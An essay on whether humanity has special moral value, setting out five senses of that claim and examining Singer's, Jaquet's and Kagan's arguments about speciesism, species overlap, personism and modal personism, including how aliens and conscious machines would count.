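# The special moral value of humanity and the charge of speciesism

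## What does it mean to say that humanity has special moral value?

Speciesism is the practice of giving more weight to some beings' interests than to the equal interests of others because of their species. This definition leaves open whether the practice is wrong. Many philosophers believe that nearly everyone engages in it in favor of humans. François Jaquet notes in *Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really* (2025) that most people treat animals in ways they would never dare treat one another. Many people also think that human extinction would be a tragedy beyond the deaths it involved, and that human ways of living are worth keeping. Since the 1970s, critics have compared the preference for humans with racism and sexism. More recently, the same comparison has appeared in arguments about whether artificial minds might one day replace humanity, and whether anyone should object if they did.

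Someone who says that humanity has special moral value could mean any of at least five things:

1. A human being's interests outweigh the equal interests of a non-human.
2. Human beings owe one another special concern.
3. The continued existence of humanity has value for its own sake.
4. Particular human goods, such as friendship, art and traditions, deserve to be kept.
5. Humanity matters only as the carrier of something else, such as consciousness.

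People who see humanity as a carrier may work as hard as anyone to prevent human extinction, so their view is easy to confuse with the others. A person can hold any one of the five views and reject the rest. Some of the views are also compatible, but nobody can consistently value humanity both for its own sake and only as a carrier.

### Counting for more

The claim that human interests outweigh equal non-human interests is a claim about moral status, which is how much a being's interests count morally for its own sake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, a dog has moral status if there is some reason to spare it suffering for its own sake. A fingernail has no moral status, so nobody needs to justify cutting one. Philosophers disagree about whether moral status comes in degrees. Some hold that a mouse's pain counts exactly as much as a human's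 if they are equally intense and last equally long, while others think the human's pain counts for more.

Two interests are "equal" in the technical sense used here when satisfying them would add the same amount to the well-being of the creatures that have them. In *What's Wrong with Speciesism*, Jaquet imagines a human, Hugh, who likes listening to Chopin, and a pig, Pete, who likes wallowing in mud, and supposes that each gains equally from his pleasure. Their interests are then equal even though they enjoy different things, and anyone who gives Hugh's interest more weight because Hugh is human is a speciesist by this definition.

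The usual rescue cases therefore do not, on their own, show that people rank humans higher in moral status. Most people would save a human adult from a fire before a rabbit, but the reason may be that the human has more to lose. The philosophers Peter Singer and Jeff McMahan both hold, on different grounds, that death is a much smaller misfortune for most animals than for an ordinary adult human. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this difference could explain the preference even if the human and the rabbit had the same status. A test for a belief in higher human status has to use cases where the human and the animal have the same amount to lose.

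Suppose a doctor has one dose of painkiller, and a man and a dog are in equal pain. She gives it to the man because he is human. She thinks a doctor from Mars ought to do the same, so she isn't acting out of loyalty to her own kind. If the last generation of humans chose to have no children and lived out their lives contentedly, she would see no loss, because nobody's interests would have suffered. Human customs don't matter to her. Consciousness isn't her reason for favoring the man either, because the dog is conscious too. She believes that humans count for more without believing any of the other four claims.

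### Owing each other more

The standard model for special concern is a parent's concern for their child. Suppose a father on a beach sees his daughter and a stranger's child in trouble in the water. Everyone on the beach has a reason to help either child, but the father has a further reason to help his daughter that no bystander shares. The two children still have the same moral status, so the lifeguard has no reason to swim to the daughter first just because she is the father's child.

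Philosophers call the reason that everybody has agent-neutral and the reason that only the father has agent-relative. Thomas Nagel drew the distinction in 1970, and Derek Parfit later gave it these names. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* explains Nagel's way of telling them apart, which is to write out the general principle behind a reason, with the letter *p* standing for any person at all, and see whether *p* turns up in the condition. On the beach the two principles are:

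- If an action will save a child, then *p* has a reason to do it.
- If an action will save *p*'s child, then *p* has a reason to do it.

In the principle about *p*'s own child, who has the reason depends on who *p* is. The same device separates two positions that both go by the name of speciesism:

- If an action will serve a human being's interests, then *p* has an extra reason to do it.
- If an action will serve the interests of a member of *p*'s own species, then *p* has an extra reason to do it.

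Absolute speciesism is the claim that human interests count for more from anyone's standpoint, including a Martian's. Indexical speciesism is the claim that humans owe one another special concern as fellow members of a species, although humans do not count for more in themselves. Oscar Horta (2010), in *What Is Speciesism?*, credits the distinction to Mark Bernstein and Dale Jamieson. The two principles recommend the same actions as long as every agent is human, so we can't tell from someone's conduct alone which one they accept. To find out, we have to ask what they think a non-human agent ought to do.

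A human sailor on a sinking ship might pull a human stranger into the lifeboat ahead of an alien passenger who has just as much to lose. She would expect an alien sailor to save the alien first, and would not blame him. Her loyalty is to humans who exist, and she would see nothing to regret in a future without humans or their arts and customs. If asked why she helped the stranger, she would say that he was one of her own. She would not mention his consciousness, which the alien also had.

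The usual objection to views like hers is that they leave human beings unprotected against outsiders. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, an account that rests entirely on fellowship gives a human a reason not to kill a human infant but gives a visiting Martian none. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants fellowship to explain the infant's moral status, which the sailor does not. She can say that the infant's capacity to suffer gives the Martian a reason to leave it alone, and that humans have an additional reason of their own. Her real opponents reject agent-relative reasons altogether. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological ethics*, simple consequentialists, for whom morality gives everyone the single aim of making things go as well as possible, hold that all moral reasons are agent-neutral. For them, special duties to one's species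 are no more basic than special duties to one's daughter. The British philosopher Bernard Williams defended a preference for fellow humans under the name of humanism, the view that being human is itself morally important.

### Humanity, human things and what humanity carries

The claims so far concern how to treat individuals, but one can also value the existence of human beings. Philosophers say that a thing has final value when it is valuable for its own sake and not as a means to something else. Happiness has final value on most views, while money is valuable only for what it brings. Final value differs from moral status because a thing without interests can have it. Many people think a great painting is worth preserving for its own sake, though nothing that happens to the painting is good or bad for it.

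A species is like the painting in this respect. Horta argues that a species cannot suffer or want anything, and talk of its "interests" is at best a metaphor, just as the group of all triangles does not have the properties of a triangle. He mentions that people cull ruddy ducks to stop them from mating with endangered white-headed ducks, killing individuals out of concern for a species. Horta takes this as a reason to care about individuals and be suspicious of caring about species. But the example also shows that valuing a species and weighing its members' interests are separate attitudes that can conflict.

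Johann Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, contrasts two reasons why humanity should survive. The first is that more happy lives are better than fewer. The second is that humanity itself has final value, and sustaining it is the fitting response to that value. Andreas Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, reports that Frick locates this value in humanity's unique intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities. Mogensen adds that a view of this sort would explain why most people want humanity to continue but don't want the population at any one time to be as large as possible.

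Someone could think that humanity's existence has special value and still be an egalitarian about animals. She might relieve a pig's pain as readily as a human's and feel no special duty to her fellow humans, yet believe that if the last human died, even peacefully, something would be lost that no other happy creatures could replace. She might also accept that people ten thousand years from now may share none of her music, habits or institutions, as long as they exist.

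Other people care about those things. Mogensen describes how the philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a bias towards keeping valuable things that already exist, even when something better could replace them. Cohen thought that treating them as interchangeable with any other source of the same amount of value reduces them to mere vehicles for value. A cellist, for example, might want people to go on forming friendships, playing string quartets and keeping the festivals she grew up with. She would be satisfied if some other kind of creature took all this up and humans faded away, because she does not think humans count for more or owe each other more. But she would see an equally happy and conscious world without any of these things as a poor exchange. Humanity could also survive without most of what she values. In *The Time Machine* (1895), H. G. Wells imagined descendants of humanity who had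 lost nearly all of it.

People who see humanity as a carrier don't think the species or its customs matter in themselves. A donor might give all her spare money to pandemic prevention because she thinks humanity is the most likely source of a future full of happy, conscious minds. She values happiness equally wherever it occurs and feels no loyalty to her species. If she learned that some other beings would fill the future with as much happiness, she would see no loss in humanity's disappearance and would give her money to another cause.

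Mogensen imagines a future in which no human organisms remain, but billions of minds run on computers. They were copied long ago from the brains of *Homo sapiens*, and their psychologies and virtual bodies are much like those of people now. He expects many readers to find this outcome very different in value from ordinary extinction. Whether humanity has survived depends on what one valued about it. A follower of Cohen will ask how closely the copies resemble existing people, and the donor will ask whether they are conscious. Mogensen also describes an attitude on which what matters is which values govern the future, and it is acceptable for descendants to become very strange, however strange that is, if they change for good reasons.

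An essay in Salon (2023) distinguishes two kinds of extinction. "Terminal extinction" occurs when *Homo sapiens* disappears forever, and "final extinction" occurs when it also leaves no successors. ("Final" here is unrelated to final value.) For someone who finds final value in the biological species, terminal extinction is a loss even if humanity leaves successors, whereas the donor has reason to fear only final extinction, or successors who turn out not to be conscious or happy. Her attitude can lead to successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for artificial minds to take humanity's place. But she may reject that view because she doubts that machines can be conscious.

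These differences hardly show in the near term. Mogensen notes that the closer the date, the more likely it is that every definition of "humanity" will give the same answer. A pandemic that killed everyone next year would destroy the species, its traditions and any future that humans might have brought about. The woman who values humanity's existence, the cellist and the donor would all want to prevent it. This may be why people rarely ask which of these three views they hold.

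### The word "speciesism"

Richard Ryder, a clinical psychologist in Oxford, coined the word "speciesism" in 1970, by his own account, which is quoted in *Science and Speciesism* (Hopster, 2022). He used it in a leaflet of about 400 words that he handed out around the city. *Speciesism* (Ryder, 2020) reproduces some of the leaflet's questions. Ryder asked why people draw a sharp moral line between humans and other animals if there is no sharp biological one. He also asked whether the offspring of a gorilla and a professor of biology would belong in a cage or a cradle, if a laboratory managed to cross the two. Another question was whether the Abominable Snowman would get a seat at the United Nations or electrodes in his brain if he turned out to be the last Neanderthal.

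Peter Singer, then a graduate student at Oxford, read the leaflet and invited Ryder to write a book with him. Ryder declined but gave him research material, and Singer published *Animal Liberation* alone in 1975. In it he defined speciesism as "a prejudice or attitude of bias" in favour of one's own species and against others, and argued that equal interests deserve equal consideration whoever has them. Both men criticised practices, above all factory farming and animal experiments.

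The word then became more general. *Speciesism and Speciescentrism* (Albersmeier 2021) shows that by 1990 Singer was also describing speciesism as a "view" about what species membership justifies, without mentioning prejudice. Defenders of a preference for humans adopted this neutral usage, since they could hardly call their own position a prejudice. Albersmeier regrets the change, and philosophers still dispute whether the word should imply wrongdoing. The word's scope was also wide. Ryder had asked about Neanderthals from the start, and he later asked about visitors from outer space. Horta's definition covers worse treatment of anyone "not classified as belonging" to a favoured species, which includes computer programs as well as animals. Elon Musk says the Google co-founder Larry Page called him a speciesist for putting humanity ahead of future digital minds.

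Ryder and Singer originally aimed the charge of speciesism at the claim that human interests outweigh the equal interests of other animals. Singer's version also covers the claim that humans owe one another special concern, because he asks each person to give equal interests equal weight. Jaquet points out that if Singer asked only for equal moral status, his charge would not cover this second claim, known as indexical speciesism. The charge did not concern the final value of humanity's existence or the preservation of human goods, and it does not apply to people who regard humanity as a carrier of consciousness. Ryder has kept to the original meaning. In *Speciesism and Painism*, Ryder (2023) writes that speciesism is still "mostly about human arrogance and discrimination against other animals". Anyone who calls the wish for humanity to survive speciesist therefore has to show how that wish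 gives unequal weight to equal interests.

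## Why is favouring humans over animals called a prejudice?

Singer's case against giving unequal weight to equal interests starts with equality among human beings. In *All Animals Are Equal*, Singer (1986) recalls that after Mary Wollstonecraft published her defence of women's rights in 1792, the Cambridge philosopher Thomas Taylor answered with an anonymous satire, *A Vindication of the Rights of Brutes*. Taylor suggested that if her arguments worked for women, they would work for dogs, cats and horses too, which he thought absurd. Singer agrees that the case for equality extends to animals but doesn't think this is absurd, because two groups can be equal without having all the same rights. It makes no sense to talk of a pig's right to vote, since a pig can't vote, just as feminists who demand a right to abortion don't demand it for men.

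People can be equal without being alike. They differ in intelligence, in kindness and even in how much pain they can feel, so anyone who based the demand for equality on people being alike would have to give it up. In *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality*, Bonnie Steinbock (1978) quotes Singer's advice on how to answer someone who claims to have found genetic differences in ability between races. He wants the opponent of racism to reply that the claim to equality does not depend on ability, rather than bet that the evidence will turn out to be wrong. For Singer, "all humans are equal" is a rule about how to treat people. He calls it the principle of equal consideration of interests, which gives equal interests equal weight, whoever has them.

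Nothing in that rule mentions humans. To have interests at all, a being must be able to suffer or to enjoy life. A schoolboy who kicks a stone along the road does nothing against the stone's interests, because the stone has none, but a mouse has an interest in not being tormented. Singer concludes that sentience, his shorthand for the capacity to suffer or enjoy life, is the only boundary of moral concern that anyone can defend. Drawing the line at intelligence would be as arbitrary as drawing it at skin colour. Put together from Jaquet's reconstruction, the whole argument runs:

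1. All humans are equal.
2. If all humans are equal, they are equal in the sense that we should give equal consideration to equal interests.
3. So we should give equal consideration to equal interests.
4. If we should do that, we should give equal consideration to the equal interests of humans and non-humans.
5. So we should give equal consideration to the equal interests of humans and non-humans.

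Singer thinks speciesism is wrong in the same way as racism. A racist gives extra weight to the interests of his own race, and a speciesist does the same for her own species.

### What unequal weight does to a decision

Suppose a farmer has time to arrange either an hour of Chopin for Hugh, a human, or an hour in the mud for Pete, a pig, and each would gain ten units of welfare from his hour. If she weighs equal interests equally, she has no reason to prefer either and might toss a coin. If she counts a pig's welfare at a fifth of a human's, she compares ten with two and always chooses Hugh.

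So far the discount only breaks a tie. But suppose the farmer could instead let Pete out of a cramped crate, which would be worth forty units to Pete. Discounted to a fifth, those forty units count as eight, so Hugh's ten still outweigh them, even though choosing Hugh produces thirty fewer units of welfare. Pete's interest outweighs Hugh's only when it is more than five times as large. Hugh's interest would also outweigh those of four pigs with ten units each at stake. In this way, as Singer puts it, a speciesist lets the interests of her own species override the *greater* interests of others. His main example is eating meat. He argues that people could get their protein from plants, so they are sacrificing the animals' most important interests for a taste.

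Someone can favour Hugh without discounting Pete's enjoyment. She may believe that pigs get little enjoyment from mud, perhaps two units an hour, so that she, like the speciesist, compares ten units for Hugh with two for Pete. If she learned that Pete's enjoyment was as great as Hugh's, she would toss a coin to choose between them, whereas the speciesist would still favour Hugh.

Nobody can measure these units directly. Hopster (2019), in *The Speciesism Debate*, doubts that interests are often similar enough across species for us to say what equal consideration would mean. Human parents suffer immensely when they lose a child, and humans can be tormented by regret, whereas green sea turtles live alone, don't care for their young and probably feel no regret. He thinks the principle is sound but may apply in only a limited number of cases. On the definition used here, interests of different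 kinds can still be equal in size, as Hugh's and Pete's are, so his worry is mainly about measurement. That problem is least serious for physical pain, and Singer asks only for rough comparisons.

### Species overlap

Most people who defend the discount appeal to humans' ability to reason, talk, or tell right from wrong, rather than to species itself. Jaquet (2024) points out in *Indirect Defenses of Speciesism Make No Sense* that such a feature must matter morally and be shared by all humans and only humans. Sentience matters morally, but mice are also sentient. Being born of human parents is common to all humans and only humans, but it seems no more relevant than eye colour.

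According to the argument from species overlap, no feature meets both conditions, because whatever capacity the defender picks, some humans lack it or some animals have it, and usually both. Babies can't reason, and psychopaths lack a moral sense. Pigs are self-aware, crows and beavers use tools, and elephants have excellent long-term memories. Many philosophers call this the argument from marginal cases. Harlan Miller suggested the newer name in 2002 because he found several problems with the old one.

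Singer asks scientists who experiment on animals whether they would do the same experiment on an orphaned human infant if many people would otherwise die. He specifies an orphan so that the parents' feelings don't complicate the answer. Adult apes, cats and mice are more aware of what is happening to them than an infant is, and as far as anyone can tell they are at least as sensitive to pain. So a scientist who would use a cat but not the infant can't be basing that choice on awareness or sensitivity to pain.

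The scientist might reply that the infant will grow into a rational adult. Singer answers that a fetus will too, so anyone who relies on this reply has to oppose abortion, and perhaps even contraception. The reply also doesn't cover humans with severe and permanent brain damage, who will never become rational.

The philosopher Stanley Benn argued that we give humans priority because rationality is the norm for humans. A human who lacks it has a deficiency, and exploiting that deficiency would be unfair, just as it would be unfair to steal from a blind man. A dog that cannot reason has no such deficiency, because it is normal for a dog. Singer replies that neither the human nor the dog is responsible for its mental level. He asks why it is fair to take advantage of a limitation that a whole species shares if it is unfair to take advantage of one individual's limitation. He thinks Benn's only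 remaining answer is that the human is one of us.

That leaves a defender of the discount with few options. She can stop giving extra weight to humans who lack the chosen capacity, which hardly anyone is willing to do. She can extend the extra weight to animals that have the capacity, but that won't protect the humans who lack it. Or she can say that being human is enough by itself. Shelly Kagan tries to find another option with modal personism, which also gives weight to the fact that a being *could* have been a person. In *A Defence of the Species Membership Approach*, Raffael Fasel bases rights on species membership, but he would give them to members of some other species as well as to humans, without testing any individual's abilities.

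The overlap argument works only against inconsistent views, and a personist who gives extra weight only to rational beings, human or not, is consistent. Jaquet adds that the argument addresses one capacity at a time and fails against features that nobody can observe. For example, the philosopher Carl Cohen claims that every human, however impaired, has a rational essence, and it is hard to imagine a counterexample.

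To close this gap, Jaquet adds the principle that a feature can justify only discrimination based on that same feature. He imagines a planet where all the bald aliens are miserable and all the hairy ones are happy. If misery strengthens a claim to help, an alien may favour the bald because they are miserable, but one who favours them because they are bald is still a racist. In the same way, rationality could not justify favouring humans *because they are human*. A defender of favouring humans therefore has to defend species itself as a reason, unless her real reason is rationality. In that case, she is using species only as a rough guide to rationality and should drop it wherever it misleads her.

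### Kagan's objections

Some people who favour humans hold that human pain simply counts for more. In *What's Wrong with Speciesism* (2016), Kagan denies that this view has to be a prejudice. Samuel Director's *Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement* (2020) quotes his definition, which is that people are prejudiced when they hold a view on evidence they would not accept as adequate elsewhere. Racists and sexists make claims about intelligence or character and cling to them when the evidence falls short. A speciesist may instead appeal directly to a moral intuition, and Kagan sees no double standard if she also gives weight to moral intuitions on other subjects. He adds that Singer, too, has only intuition to support limiting moral concern to sentient beings.

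*Why Speciesism Is Not a Prejudice* (Rossi 2022) draws a similar contrast. In the nineteenth century, many white scientists believed that Black Americans were almost insensitive to pain. These scientists were right that sentience matters morally, but their belief about Black people was false and unjustified. Someone who thinks species matters in itself makes no factual claim of this kind.

But a racist could drop the bad science as well. Hopster asks what would stop him from claiming, as a basic intuition, that pain matters more when a white man feels it. Most people would still call him a racist, so bad evidence can't be all that is wrong with racism. Singer (2016), in *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, replied that Kagan had misconstrued him. According to Jaquet, Singer's complaint had always been that speciesists break the principle of equal consideration, not that they reason badly about evidence.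 This also weakens Director's own argument that well-informed and sincere experts disagree about speciesism and so can't reasonably call each other prejudiced, because one side may be recommending unjust treatment even if everyone is entitled to their beliefs.

Kagan's second objection is to Singer's principle that we should give equal consideration to "like" interests. Kagan argues that "like" has two possible meanings and that Singer's argument fails on either.

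"Like" could mean equal in welfare, as with Hugh and Pete, but the principle then conflicts with several things most people believe. Kagan imagines two prisoners who are equally miserable for equally long, one innocent and the other justly serving a sentence for a horrible crime. Many people think the innocent prisoner's suffering matters more. Jaquet adds two more cases. If we could give the same amount of welfare to someone wretched or to someone very happy, most of us would choose the wretched person. And nearly everyone thinks parents should give their own child's interests more weight than a stranger's. If equal interests can deserve unequal weight in these cases, a speciesist may say the same of human and animal interests.

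Alternatively, "like" could mean alike in every morally relevant respect. Hardly anyone would deny the principle on this reading, because it leaves open which respects are relevant, and being human might be one of them. To conclude that Hugh and Pete deserve equal weight, Singer would have to assume that being human isn't relevant, which is what he set out to prove.

Singer chose the first meaning, equality in welfare, and tried to answer the example of the prisoners. He replied that someone who counts everybody's interests equally can still favour punishing the guilty, because punishment deters crime and future victims have interests too. Jaquet finds this beside the point. Kagan's example concerns how much the guilty man's suffering matters, and a good reason to imprison him doesn't settle that. Suppose a prison nurse has one painkiller for the two men, who are in equal pain, and nobody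 will find out who got it. Deterrence gives her no reason to prefer either man. Many people would still say that the innocent man has the better claim, which is incompatible with Singer's principle. Even if Singer were right about the prisoners, he would still have to answer the examples of the wretched and the parents. Retreating to equal moral status would accommodate the example of the parents, but also the special duties among humans that indexical speciesists believe in.

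Jaquet also thinks that Singer assumes his conclusion after all. A speciesist by definition gives some equal interests unequal weight, so she already rejects the principle and needs a reason to accept it. Singer's reason is human equality. But a narrower rule, that we should give equal weight to the equal interests of all *humans*, accounts for human equality just as well. It also fits the common belief that only humans are equal. Singer would no doubt ask why the rule should stop at humans. The speciesist has an answer, and Singer can't dismiss it as arbitrary without assuming that species is irrelevant.

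### A merely biological difference

Jaquet still believes that speciesism is wrong. As a utilitarian, he even suspects that Singer has correctly identified why. But he wants an argument that could move people who aren't utilitarians, and he builds one on the difference between bodies and minds. Skin colour, sex and body shape are biological properties, which we have because we have bodies. Rationality, self-consciousness and sentience are psychological. Some biological properties bring psychological ones with them, as a complex nervous system may bring sentience. Others imply nothing about a creature's mind, and Jaquet calls these *merely* biological. His argument is short:

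1. We should give equal consideration to the equal interests of beings that differ only in merely biological ways.
2. If so, we should give equal consideration to the equal interests of humans and non-humans, because being human is a merely biological property.
3. So we should give equal consideration to the equal interests of humans and non-humans.

The premise about biology explains why nobody's interests count for less because of dark skin, red hair or small feet. Jaquet also borrows a case from the philosopher James Rachels, who discussed the science-fiction story *The Teacher from Mars*. The teacher has a fully human mind but a different kind of body, and his pupils on Earth torment him. They are plainly in the wrong, which Jaquet explains by saying that they discriminate against him for something merely biological.

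This premise avoids most of Kagan's counterexamples. Guilt depends on what someone intended and did, and misery is a state of mind, so neither is merely biological. Parenthood is a harder case because it looks like a biological relation and seems to matter morally. Jaquet responds by distinguishing biological parents from social ones. Suppose Jim, who is infertile, steals Sam's sperm and uses it to inseminate Pam, who gives birth to Jill. Jaquet thinks that Jim has a father's duties to Jill and Sam has none, and that parents with one biological and one adopted child should not give extra weight to the biological child's interests. Anyone who thinks that Sam owes Jill even a little will see the case as a counterexample to the premise.

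Age raises a similar difficulty. American states let people drive and vote only from a certain age, and hardly anyone objects. Jaquet's main reply is that a child's interests still count as much as an adult's equal interests. Children have a weaker interest in voting, and would endanger others by driving. He also argues that the age of the body is only a stand-in for the age of the mind. If surgeons could move a twenty-year-old mind into a ten-year-old body, the resulting person should be allowed to vote.

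A reviewer asked about a donor heart that could go to a 90-year-old man or a 25-year-old man. Jaquet answers that their interests aren't equal, because the younger man would gain many more years from the heart. The two also differ in psychological age, and his principle doesn't cover people who differ psychologically.

But Hugh and Pete also differ psychologically. Hugh can reason and make long-term plans, and Pete presumably can't. If the principle doesn't cover the two heart patients, it doesn't cover Hugh and Pete either. Jaquet would say, correctly, that being human is the only thing that separates *all* humans from *all* non-humans. This shows that nobody may give Hugh's pleasure extra weight *because he is human*. A personist can still give it extra weight because Hugh is rational without breaking any rule of Jaquet's. So the argument, if it succeeds, rules out speciesism in the strict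 sense, but showing that humans and pigs deserve equal weight would also require refuting personism.

Rossi questions the premise about biology, arguing that species is less superficial than skin colour. We know skin colour is irrelevant, Rossi says, because everyone already treats similar traits, such as eye colour, as irrelevant. Even a racist would probably not treat his family differently if they woke up with brown skin. But if your family woke up as cockroaches, without human minds, Rossi thinks you would have reason enough to treat them differently. This example changes their minds as well as their species, so it can't show which change matters. If they kept their minds and lost only their human bodies, as in the Martian's case, most people would probably agree with Jaquet.

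Rossi makes a better point, that the Martian case shows a being can deserve full consideration without being human, but not that being human counts for nothing. Being human might be one of several ways to qualify. To test that, we need to compare a human and an animal with similar minds in equal pain, such as a man with severe brain damage and a pig. Their differences are merely biological, so Jaquet's premise applies directly, yet many people feel sure that the man's pain matters more. Jaquet warns that speciesism has corrupted our intuitions about animals and that we shouldn't trust them. But his premise is also supported by intuitions, about skin, hair and feet. He needs an independent reason to trust these and distrust the others, and he looks for one in the psychology of eating meat.

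Jaquet also claims that his premise, unlike Singer's, doesn't assume the conclusion. Some defenders of speciesism accept the premise and dispute only that being human is merely biological, because they think of humanity as a community. Jaquet replies that some humans live outside any community and are still human. One can accept his premise before deciding about species, but a speciesist who agrees that species is merely biological can respond as Jaquet did to Singer, by offering a narrower rule that merely biological differences never matter, except for species. This rule explains the cases of skin, hair and sex just as well as Jaquet's does. Jaquet could object that the exception looks ad hoc, but Singer could have made the same objection to a principle of equality that covers only humans.

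Jaquet does change what speciesists have to explain. They now have to say why the biological category of species matters when sex and skin colour do not, rather than deny a sweeping principle that also conflicts with desert and parental duty. Williams tried to answer that question, and "it just does" is a weak answer from anyone who would not accept it from a racist.

### Weighing interests and valuing humanity

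If Jaquet's argument works, it defeats absolute speciesism, the view that even a Martian should put humans first. It also threatens indexical speciesism when the supposed bond between humans is purely biological. If shared genes give Sam no duties to Jill, the far more distant relation between any two humans is unlikely to create any. A bond based on a shared history or way of life might still create duties, since Jaquet accepts that friends have special duties to each other. But such a bond would leave out some humans and arguably include some animals.

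The wish for humanity to continue is harder to criticise this way. Suppose the present generation could leave the Earth either to human descendants or to other creatures who would be just as happy, and the choice made nobody now alive better or worse off. A woman who prefers the human descendants hasn't discounted anyone's pleasure or pain. She could give Pete's ten units the same weight as Hugh's and keep her preference. Hopster, who defends Singer's principle, suggests that humanity's accumulated knowledge, art and institutions arguably make the species worth preserving, perhaps more so than other species, and that thinking so need not be mere prejudice. The cellist who wants friendship and string quartets to survive need not discount anyone's pleasure or pain either.

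The examples of skin colour and sex concern how much weight to give to someone's interests, so they wouldn't support a critic who extended Jaquet's premise to say that a merely biological category can't have final value either. This new claim also wouldn't count against people like Frick, who value humanity for its intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities.

Both questions arise when keeping humanity going would harm other creatures. If saving the species required painful experiments on a million pigs, equal consideration would rule out counting the pigs' pain at a fifth of the same pain in humans. It would not determine how much the survival of humanity is worth, or whether it is worth that much pain.

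## Is there something about human beings that justifies giving them more weight?

Jaquet's argument is only about species, so someone who accepts it may still count a pig's pain for less because the pig can't reason or lacks some other feature that humans have.

We can test each feature by asking how much weight it would give to an alien with a mind much like a human's but no biological relation to us, and to a conscious machine that can think and feel. If it would give both as much weight as a human being, then its defender values something that humans happen to have, and she has no reason to put humans first once others have it too.

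### Persons

Personism is the view that moral importance depends on capacities such as self-awareness and rationality, whatever the species. As McMahan explains in *On 'Modal Personism'*, Kagan uses "person" to mean anyone who is self-conscious and at least minimally rational. Kagan thinks that a person's interests count for more than an animal's equal interests, but that animals still count for a lot.

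Kagan asks us to imagine a human and a mouse with equally painful toothaches, and finds it more important to cure the human's. In *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*, Lloyd (2021) replies that the human has more to lose because a toothache keeps her from her friends and her work. To remove that difference, he imagines a human and a dog who each stub a toe while wandering about with nothing to do. The pain fades quickly and both forget it at once. Lloyd thinks the two pains matter equally. Kagan at first agreed in conversation, but later told Lloyd that he was inclined to count the human's pain for more, though the intuition was weaker than in the toothache case.

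A post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics about one of Kagan's lectures makes the more general objection that different rights require different capacities, and that a right not to be tortured requires only the ability to suffer. What matters about suffering is how unpleasant it is, which does not depend on the victim's ability to reason.

Personism is easier to defend as a view about killing and using others. Many philosophers think that rights exist to protect people's ability to plan and run their own lives, which animals can do much less well. Lloyd describes a rule of this sort, under which nobody may inflict *h* units of pain on a victim unless doing so produces at least *m* × *h* units of pleasure, where *m* rises with the victim's status. If *m* is 10 for a person and 2 for a dog, inflicting 5 units of pain must produce at least 50 units of pleasure if the victim is a person, but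 only 10 if it is a dog. A rule like this would explain why many people would let a vet kill one rabbit to save five others with its organs, but would not let a surgeon do the same to a human.

Babies and people with severe brain damage can't plan their lives either. If *m* depends on what someone can actually do, a surgeon may take organs from a brain-damaged man about as readily as a vet may take them from a rabbit. Lloyd expects most people to reject this, and to give the man and a newborn much the same rights as anyone else. A personist can reply that the baby and the man still count because they feel pain, but so does the rabbit. In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), McMahan made the right not to be killed depend on actual capacities and accepted what follows for severely impaired humans, which few people are willing to do.

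The alien passes this test easily, and so does the machine if it is rational and self-aware. Either would outrank a newborn human. According to Sebo's (2019) review of Kagan's book *How to Count Animals*, Kagan also thinks that any being able to set and pursue goals counts morally to some degree, even if it has no feelings. So a machine with no inner life might still have some claim on us.

### Beings who could have been persons

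Kagan's modal personism gives persons a higher moral status and extends it to beings who could have been persons. Suppose a girl suffers brain damage in an accident and grows up with the mental capacities of a dog. She isn't a person and can't become one, but she would have been one without the accident. No ordinary dog could have been a person, so Kagan gives her interests more weight than the dog's. Being human matters indirectly, because the reason an impaired human could have been a person is normally that typical humans are persons.

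Some humans might not qualify. Kagan considers someone born without the genes needed to grow a person's brain. If her genes are essential to who she is, a child with different genes would have been somebody else, so she could never have been a person. Kagan doubts that a small genetic change would have produced a different child, but if it would, his intuition is that her status is no higher than that of an animal with a similar mind. Jaquet compares two equally impaired women, Grace, for whom something went wrong in the womb, and Jane, whose impairment is genetic. Kagan would rank Grace well above Jane. Jaquet put the case to a number of people, and none shared this reaction.

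McMahan thinks Kagan's view would exclude far more humans than Kagan supposes. He argues that each of us is essentially a mind, not a human organism. If surgeons moved your cerebrum into another body, for example, you would go with it. On this account, a body that has never been conscious is not yet anyone, and could not have been you or anyone else. Most severely impaired people lost the physical basis for personhood before they became conscious, so McMahan concludes that they could not have been persons. Only someone injured after becoming conscious, such as a girl hurt in a car crash, could have been one. Kagan can reject this account of what we are, as many philosophers do, and McMahan himself calls it controversial.

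McMahan's other objection doesn't depend on it. Kagan's original definition covers those who could have been persons but no longer can be. It therefore includes an anencephalic infant, one born without most of its brain, and excludes a healthy newborn, who is not a person yet but soon will be. McMahan cannot believe that the anencephalic infant has the higher status. In his later book Kagan also gives weight to potential, so the newborn is no longer excluded. But a healthy foetus near birth is much closer to being a person than a severely impaired adult is. If closeness counts, a late abortion might be worse than killing an impaired adult whose care had become a burden, and McMahan expects most people to find that hard to accept.

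It is also unclear why missed possibilities should matter at all. Kagan suggests that it is reasonable to regret a lost good more when it was nearly ours. DeGrazia (2016), in *Modal Personhood and Moral Status*, agrees, but points out that regret doesn't change what someone is due. If an American football kicker hits the post with a kick he would normally have made, his team's supporters will be more upset than if he had missed by a wide margin, but the team still gets no points. DeGrazia then applies Kagan's reasoning to sentience. A mouse whose brain failed before birth never feels anything, but it could have been sentient. It seems odd to conclude that it therefore has the moral status of a mouse that can feel.

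Lloyd looks for a better explanation on Kagan's behalf and suggests that bad luck, such as an accident in the womb, surely shouldn't be able to strip someone of nearly all her moral status. But Kagan needs bad luck to mean narrowly missing something. Lloyd imagines a child whose parents lost their fortune on the stock market just before the birth, and another whose family has been poor for generations. Only the first child came close to being rich, but nobody thinks she has the greater claim to help. If closeness doesn't matter for money, we need a reason to think it matters for minds. The appeal to luck also creates a problem for a view Kagan and Lloyd share, that a dog born with a human mind by a genetic fluke would have a higher status. Such a dog has had very good luck, and if bad luck can't drastically lower anyone's status, it isn't obvious why good luck can raise it.

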